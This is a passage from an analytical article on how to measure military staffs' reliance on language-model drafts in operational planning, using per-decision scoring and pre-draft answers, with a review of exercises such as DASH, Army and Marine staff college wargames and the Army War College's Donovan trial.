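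A second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the judge started from a number in the rulebook and could only adjust the ruling, and 14% to 16% when it set the number freely. Totals understated much of this change. A panel of four judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and the count behind it changed every time a judge ran again.

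Measures of appropriate reliance depend on individual verdicts, because each one labels a piece of advice as right or wrong. Suppose a judge's verdicts on plans changed 15% of the time between runs. If the errors are random and independent, about 8% of the verdicts in each run are wrong (2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.15). If half the advice is good, a planner who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad would appear to accept about 8% of the bad advice. Any consistent bias in the judge would add more errors.

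The exercise had no correct answers, so Epstein measured only how stable the rulings were. No one has tested whether grading with a rubric behaves the same way. Still, it takes little effort to run an AI grader twice, report how many verdicts change, and count how many verdicts each conclusion depends on.

### Scoring each decision separately

A single grade for an order can't show that the draft helped with the crossing site and did harm with the start time. Graders can find this out by scoring the decision elements one at a time. For each element where the planner's first answer differed from the draft, experts rate both options from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from the model. Here is an invented result:

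| Decision element | First answer (rating) | Draft (rating) | Final order | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing site | south (4) | north (7) | north | gained 3 |
| Start time | 0500 (8) | 0400 (3) | 0400 | lost 5 |
| Reserve | two battalions (7) | one battalion (5) | two battalions | avoided losing 2 |
| Boundary | road (5) | stream (8) | road | missed gaining 3 |

The planner followed one of two pieces of good advice and rejected one of two pieces of bad advice, so both rates are 50%. By the ratings, the mistake about the start time outweighed the gain from the better site, leaving the order 2 points worse than the planner's first answers. The best use of the draft would have made it 6 points better than those answers.

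Ratings suit plans better than labels of right and wrong because they allow for two acceptable options. If one reserve gets a 6 and the other a 7, and the experts' ratings differ by 2 points, the choice is weak evidence about the planner's judgement, and the analyst should leave it unclassified.

Experts should rate some elements together, because whether one is a good choice can depend on another. The 0400 start, for example, may be bad only because the bridging equipment can't reach the northern site by then, and it might be fine at the southern site.

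With ratings from enough planners, a staff could learn which decisions to let the model draft. If drafts regularly improve the choice of site but worsen the start time, the engineers can set the start time before anyone opens the draft.

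## What trials with military staffs have recorded

No published study appears to have computed weight of advice or draft survival for a staff product that officers wrote with a language model. The French naval study of sonar analysts models the effect of advice, but its subjects sort images rather than edit drafts. Staff colleges, headquarters and laboratories in several countries have tried language models in planning since 2024, and their published accounts mostly cover speed, quality and officers' opinions. A few describe events that would have provided enough data to calculate a reliance measure if a planner had recorded one more piece of information.

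The nearest figure to draft survival comes from CADET, a knowledge-based planner that predates language models and expanded a commander's concept into a table of up to 500 timed tasks. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which CADET planned five brigade attacks and a retired officer edited the tables. The officer changed or deleted at most 2–3% of the entries, so at least 97% survived. Nine serving or recently retired officers then graded these tables and tables by human staffs, without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, CADET's tables averaged 4.2 and the staffs' tables averaged 4.4, a difference well within the spread of the grades.

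The 97% is hard to interpret. Editing took about 20 minutes per table, or 2.4 seconds per entry for a table of 500, and Kott and colleagues report that users had trouble understanding CADET's tables. The officer may have agreed with nearly everything or may not have followed it closely enough to object. The main decisions also came from the human concept that CADET started with, so the 97% is weak evidence about who chose the plan.

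### Who used the tool, and for what

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in 2024–25 and gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage rates. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers later on, perhaps because students who got poor answers had stopped using it.

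Students also used the model more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a sustainment or information planner. In the final exercise, many students worked in their own fields, felt little need for the model and often found its answers redundant. But the staffs in that exercise were also much larger, and students tended to ask each other before asking the model, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

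This pattern is a little worrying, because officers are least able to spot a mistake in a field they don't know. Usage rates can't show whether they adopted any mistakes. By that measure, an officer who sends forty prompts about formatting is a heavier user than one who asks a single question and takes the main effort from the answer. The Marine data therefore give a usage rate for each planning step but no measure of reliance.

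Chapa and Cantu recommend that teams compare their own analysis with the model's at set points in the process. If the college saved each team's analysis just before the comparison, it would have the first answers needed to calculate weight of advice and the switch fraction.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency tested a tool for planning under time pressure with 71 participants, some on a specialist officer programme and others on an army tactical course. The researchers used surveys, observation and focus groups. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI*, participants found the tool useful for searching and summarising orders and manuals, but many felt that verifying its answers took too long. Officers who feel this way can stop using the tool or stop checking its answers. A log of which answers they checked would show which they did, but a survey of opinions won't.

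The tool also struggled with maps. Colonel Ryan Bell, commander of the brigade that drafted its orders with AI at Fort Polk, likewise says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models don't understand three-dimensional space and so aren't good for developing courses of action. Officers who share this view might keep a model's sustainment paragraph and reject its route, which is another reason to score decision elements separately.

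### Staffs with and without a model

The Army Command and General Staff College compared two ways of doing mission analysis. Fourteen students used the usual methods with minimal AI support. Two others built AI agents on Vantage, an Army data platform made by Palantir, and had the agents produce a parallel brief. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the first group took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours, and the second about two hours, or roughly 4 person-hours. It rates the AI brief as 60% equivalent to the human one, rising to 90% when slides that depended on maps and diagrams are excluded.

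The fourteen students didn't edit the AI's brief, so the 60% equivalence figure describes how similar two separately produced briefs were, not how much of an AI draft survived editing. The article doesn't give the scoring rules. The figure would be a valuable baseline for unaided work if another group had edited the AI's brief and the college had scored the result on the same scale.

However, the score is a poor measure of quality because 100% means an exact match with the students' brief, so any improvement on their work lowers it. According to the article, the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The AI brief lacked elements such as risk assessments because the agents' instructions had gaps.

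A Norwegian exercise, Comprehensive Shield, came closer to the design needed for a group weight. In June 2025, three teams there planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's planning method without AI, another used the same method with AI, and the third used AI with a method based on systems thinking and design. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) reports that the team using NATO's method with AI used the tool continuously and felt less mental strain. The third team used it less because it didn't fit their method.

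An analyst could list the decisions in the AI's drafts and check how many appear in the plans of the two teams that used the NATO method. But with one team per condition, any difference might come from who was on the team. The exercise is part of a master's programme, so the college could repeat the comparison with new students and build up a sample.

A British evaluation had only two participants, both former operational planners. Turner, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, used planning material based on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily. A language model proposed a long list of decisive conditions, the situations a campaign must bring about to succeed. The researchers observed the planners, interviewed them afterwards, and concluded that people and software did better together than either would have alone. They attributed part of the tool's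 value to the novelty of its output rather than its accuracy.

The natural measure is the share of proposals the planners adopted. Turner and colleagues also had recordings and products from five days of planning, which could show whether an adopted proposal was new or had already come up.

In summer 2025, battle managers in DASH 2, one of a series of US Air Force experiments, matched weapons to targets with and without AI tools. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes a general on the project as saying that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds.

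DASH 3 added Canadian and British operators and more complex plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the company behind that tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narratives in the briefing package. A headquarters in combat might not have anyone free to do this.

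These percentages compare the machines' plans with people's plans and don't measure what operators did after seeing a recommendation. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", which is an opinion about their quality, not a measure of how much of each plan operators kept. The switch fraction would suit the task of choosing a weapon from a list if the Air Force also logged each operator's unaided choice.

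If the DASH 3 figures hold up, they are also a reason not to treat heavy editing as a sign of good judgement. An operator whose own plans are sound half the time could easily make a tool's plan worse by rewriting it.

Other trials provide less usable data. Breaking Defense reports that during GIDE 9, one of a series of Pentagon experiments, one team of staff officers used AI on a logistics problem and another used traditional methods. That design could yield a group weight if both teams' decisions were recorded. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes soldiers trying COA-GPT in California in July 2026, but gives no figures on what they kept or rejected.

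### Corrections during wargames

The Army staff college has also used language models as wargame referees. On 12 November 2025, 32 officers in two groups tested plans for a campaign in the Pacific. They completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). After each turn, the model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, positions and supplies, and the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check these results.

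The officers repeatedly corrected optimistic loss estimates and raised the enemy's lethality, but the article doesn't count these corrections. A list of the model's figures and the officers' replacements would show how often they overruled the model and by how much. It wouldn't give the weight of advice, because nobody estimated the losses before seeing the model's figure. It also wouldn't show whether the officers agreed with the figures they left unchanged. A thousand words take about four minutes to read, so they may not have checked every number.

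In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage that the sustainment planners had missed. The planners had no first answer to switch from, so a switch fraction would not count what may have been the model's most useful contribution.

An earlier wargame at the college came very close to a before-and-after record. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a turn in which three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy ones. The model left the friendly side with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model had assumed full air and artillery support, whereas the staff had unconsciously assumed that the support would have little effect. They then reran the turn with different assumptions:

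| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The staff decided that the original result was sound. The article records only a "gut check", not an estimate the staff wrote down beforehand, so the weight of advice can't be calculated. If they had first estimated 55%, for example, accepting 75% would give a weight of 1, and settling on 65% would give 0.5.

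In the reruns, the model's answers changed sensibly with the assumptions, but all four came from the same model, so they can't show that 75% was a good estimate or that the staff was right to give way. Detailed prompts consistently favoured the friendly side, and a shorter prompt gave more realistic results when the staff ran both in parallel. An analyst who saved the model's answers without the prompts would miss the effect of prompt wording.

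In the college's most lopsided case, 61 students acted as a division staff for two weeks while a single medical service officer used a language model to play the corps headquarters above them. The officer had little experience in targeting or intelligence collection. The intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with the model, though they had rarely exceeded three in earlier years, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026).

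Draft survival would be unusually easy to measure here, since one officer issued the text and no other section had to add its own work. If the officer contributed three of the 20 pages in each summary, the other 17, or 85%, came from the model. But a high figure wouldn't mean that the officer had weighed the content and agreed with it, because much of it lay outside the officer's expertise. The article warns that such exercises can yield "voluminous but shallow products".

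The students received the model's text as guidance from a higher headquarters, which a staff normally has to follow. A study of the division's own drafting would not record their use of this text as reliance on AI. The model also received its own summaries as reference material, so some of its later output was based on its own earlier text.

### A flawed first recommendation

The Army War College has the clearest account of a staff deferring to a bad draft. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which plan for a whole region, played a game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a tool from Scale AI that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first, but the team asked it for solutions as soon as they were allowed to. The resulting plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

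The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, conclude that Donovan's recommendation anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game. They rightly call their evidence anecdotal, because a team without Donovan might have overlooked the same limits and there is no count of how many players deferred to it.

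However, the order of events was nearly ideal for measurement. The team had time to think before it consulted the model, so any notes from that phase could serve as its first answers. Comparing those notes with the team's plan right after the consultation, and with its plan after the players noticed the flaw, would show which decisions changed and which changed back. The final plan alone could be misleading, because if the team had thrown out Donovan's plan completely, draft survival would be zero even though the draft had misdirected the team for half an hour.

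Some of Donovan's advice deserved little weight. During a week-long game in May 2025, war gamers at the college found that its movement times and similar figures were guesses rather than calculations (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*). An average measure of reliance on Donovan therefore shouldn't combine its travel times with its summaries of orders.

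Wilcox and Metcalf describe another exercise in which Army strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyber-attack. The strategists' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, which suggests that they resisted its advice on at least one point. But neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the facilitator considered a serious gap, and comparing the two texts can't reveal an omission they share.

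### Priorities that nobody set

US Forces Japan used language models in real campaign planning. Its planners worked mostly on classified networks, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Denzel (2026), one of those planners, reports experience rather than measurements in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*.

The models repeatedly produced orderly descriptions of the command's purpose, but each description worked only by ranking one of the command's roles below another. After seeing where each one failed, the planners recommended that the commander accept three separate roles without ranking them. The models' drafts helped the planners reach this recommendation, though it may contain little of the models' wording.

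Denzel worries more about staffs that stop once they have an orderly draft. A fluent plan can give every objective equal weight and leave open which matters most when resources run short. Denzel has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision.

Suppose a draft tells a division to seize the crossing, protect the town and preserve its bridging equipment. The staff rewrites every sentence and corrects two of the timings. Edit distance is high, and a count of decision elements shows officers overruling the model. But the order still doesn't say which objective to give up if the division can't achieve all three. Text measures miss the draft's influence on this omission because neither document contains the choice.

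Language models may not be the reason staffs write evenly balanced plans. Staffs wrote such plans long before the models existed, as Denzel acknowledges, though slow drafting used to force planners to dwell on the difficult parts. Researchers could test the models' influence by asking planners which objective gives way when objectives conflict, once before they see the draft and again when they finish, and by asking a group without a draft as well. If planners could answer at the start but the order contains no answer, the draft may have led them to drop a judgement they had already made.

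### A minimal record for an exercise

Turner and colleagues found that records of planners' dialogue and thinking aren't readily available. An exercise could fill much of that gap by keeping four things:

| Item | Question it answers | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each planner's short answers on key decisions, written before opening the draft | What did this planner think beforehand? | Switch fraction and weight of advice |
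| All prompts and model responses, with times | What did the model propose, and had a planner already suggested it? | Identifying steering; choosing the draft to compare |
| Version history of the staff's documents | Who changed each decision, and was it before or after new reports arrived? | Draft survival at each handover |
| The final product | What did subordinate units receive? | Final draft survival, provenance and decision elements |

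Five questions are probably enough: the main effort, the crossing site, the start time, the greatest risk and the objective to give up if objectives conflict. Planners should answer without talking to each other. If each planner takes two minutes, a staff of fourteen spends 28 person-minutes, less than 1% of the roughly 70 person-hours that students at the Army staff college spent on mission analysis. The other three items are mostly existing files that somebody needs to save.

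Each of the fourteen planners gives a first answer, but the order contains only one answer, so the analyst should report how many planners first chose each option. Suppose the draft recommends the northern site and the order selects it. If four of the fourteen favoured that site before they saw the draft, the draft is a plausible reason for the choice. If twelve already favoured it, the draft probably changed little.

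Classification is the main obstacle, because the War College's game and much of the planning at US Forces Japan took place on classified networks, where outside researchers can't read the prompts or the drafts. A cleared officer could score the decisions inside the headquarters and release only the totals after a security review. An unclassified scenario avoids the problem, and the Air Force kept classification low in DASH partly so that allies could take part. A staff may also start a document on one network and finish it on another, which breaks the version history unless someone saves a copy on both networks.

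Version control is another problem. The officers in the November wargame kept their work on a shared Google Drive, which records who pasted a paragraph but not where it came from. Twenty pages from a chatbot would look like one officer's edit. The officers also had to re-establish the context with new prompts when the model reached its memory limit, so a single wargame could be spread over several conversations. In the mission analysis experiment, one agent compiled the brief from other agents' outputs and never saw the original scenario. To trace an error in that brief, an analyst would need every intermediate output as well as the brief itself.

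One person in the exercise should have the job of exporting each conversation before it closes and saving a dated copy whenever a document passes from one cell to another, because planners on a deadline won't remember to.
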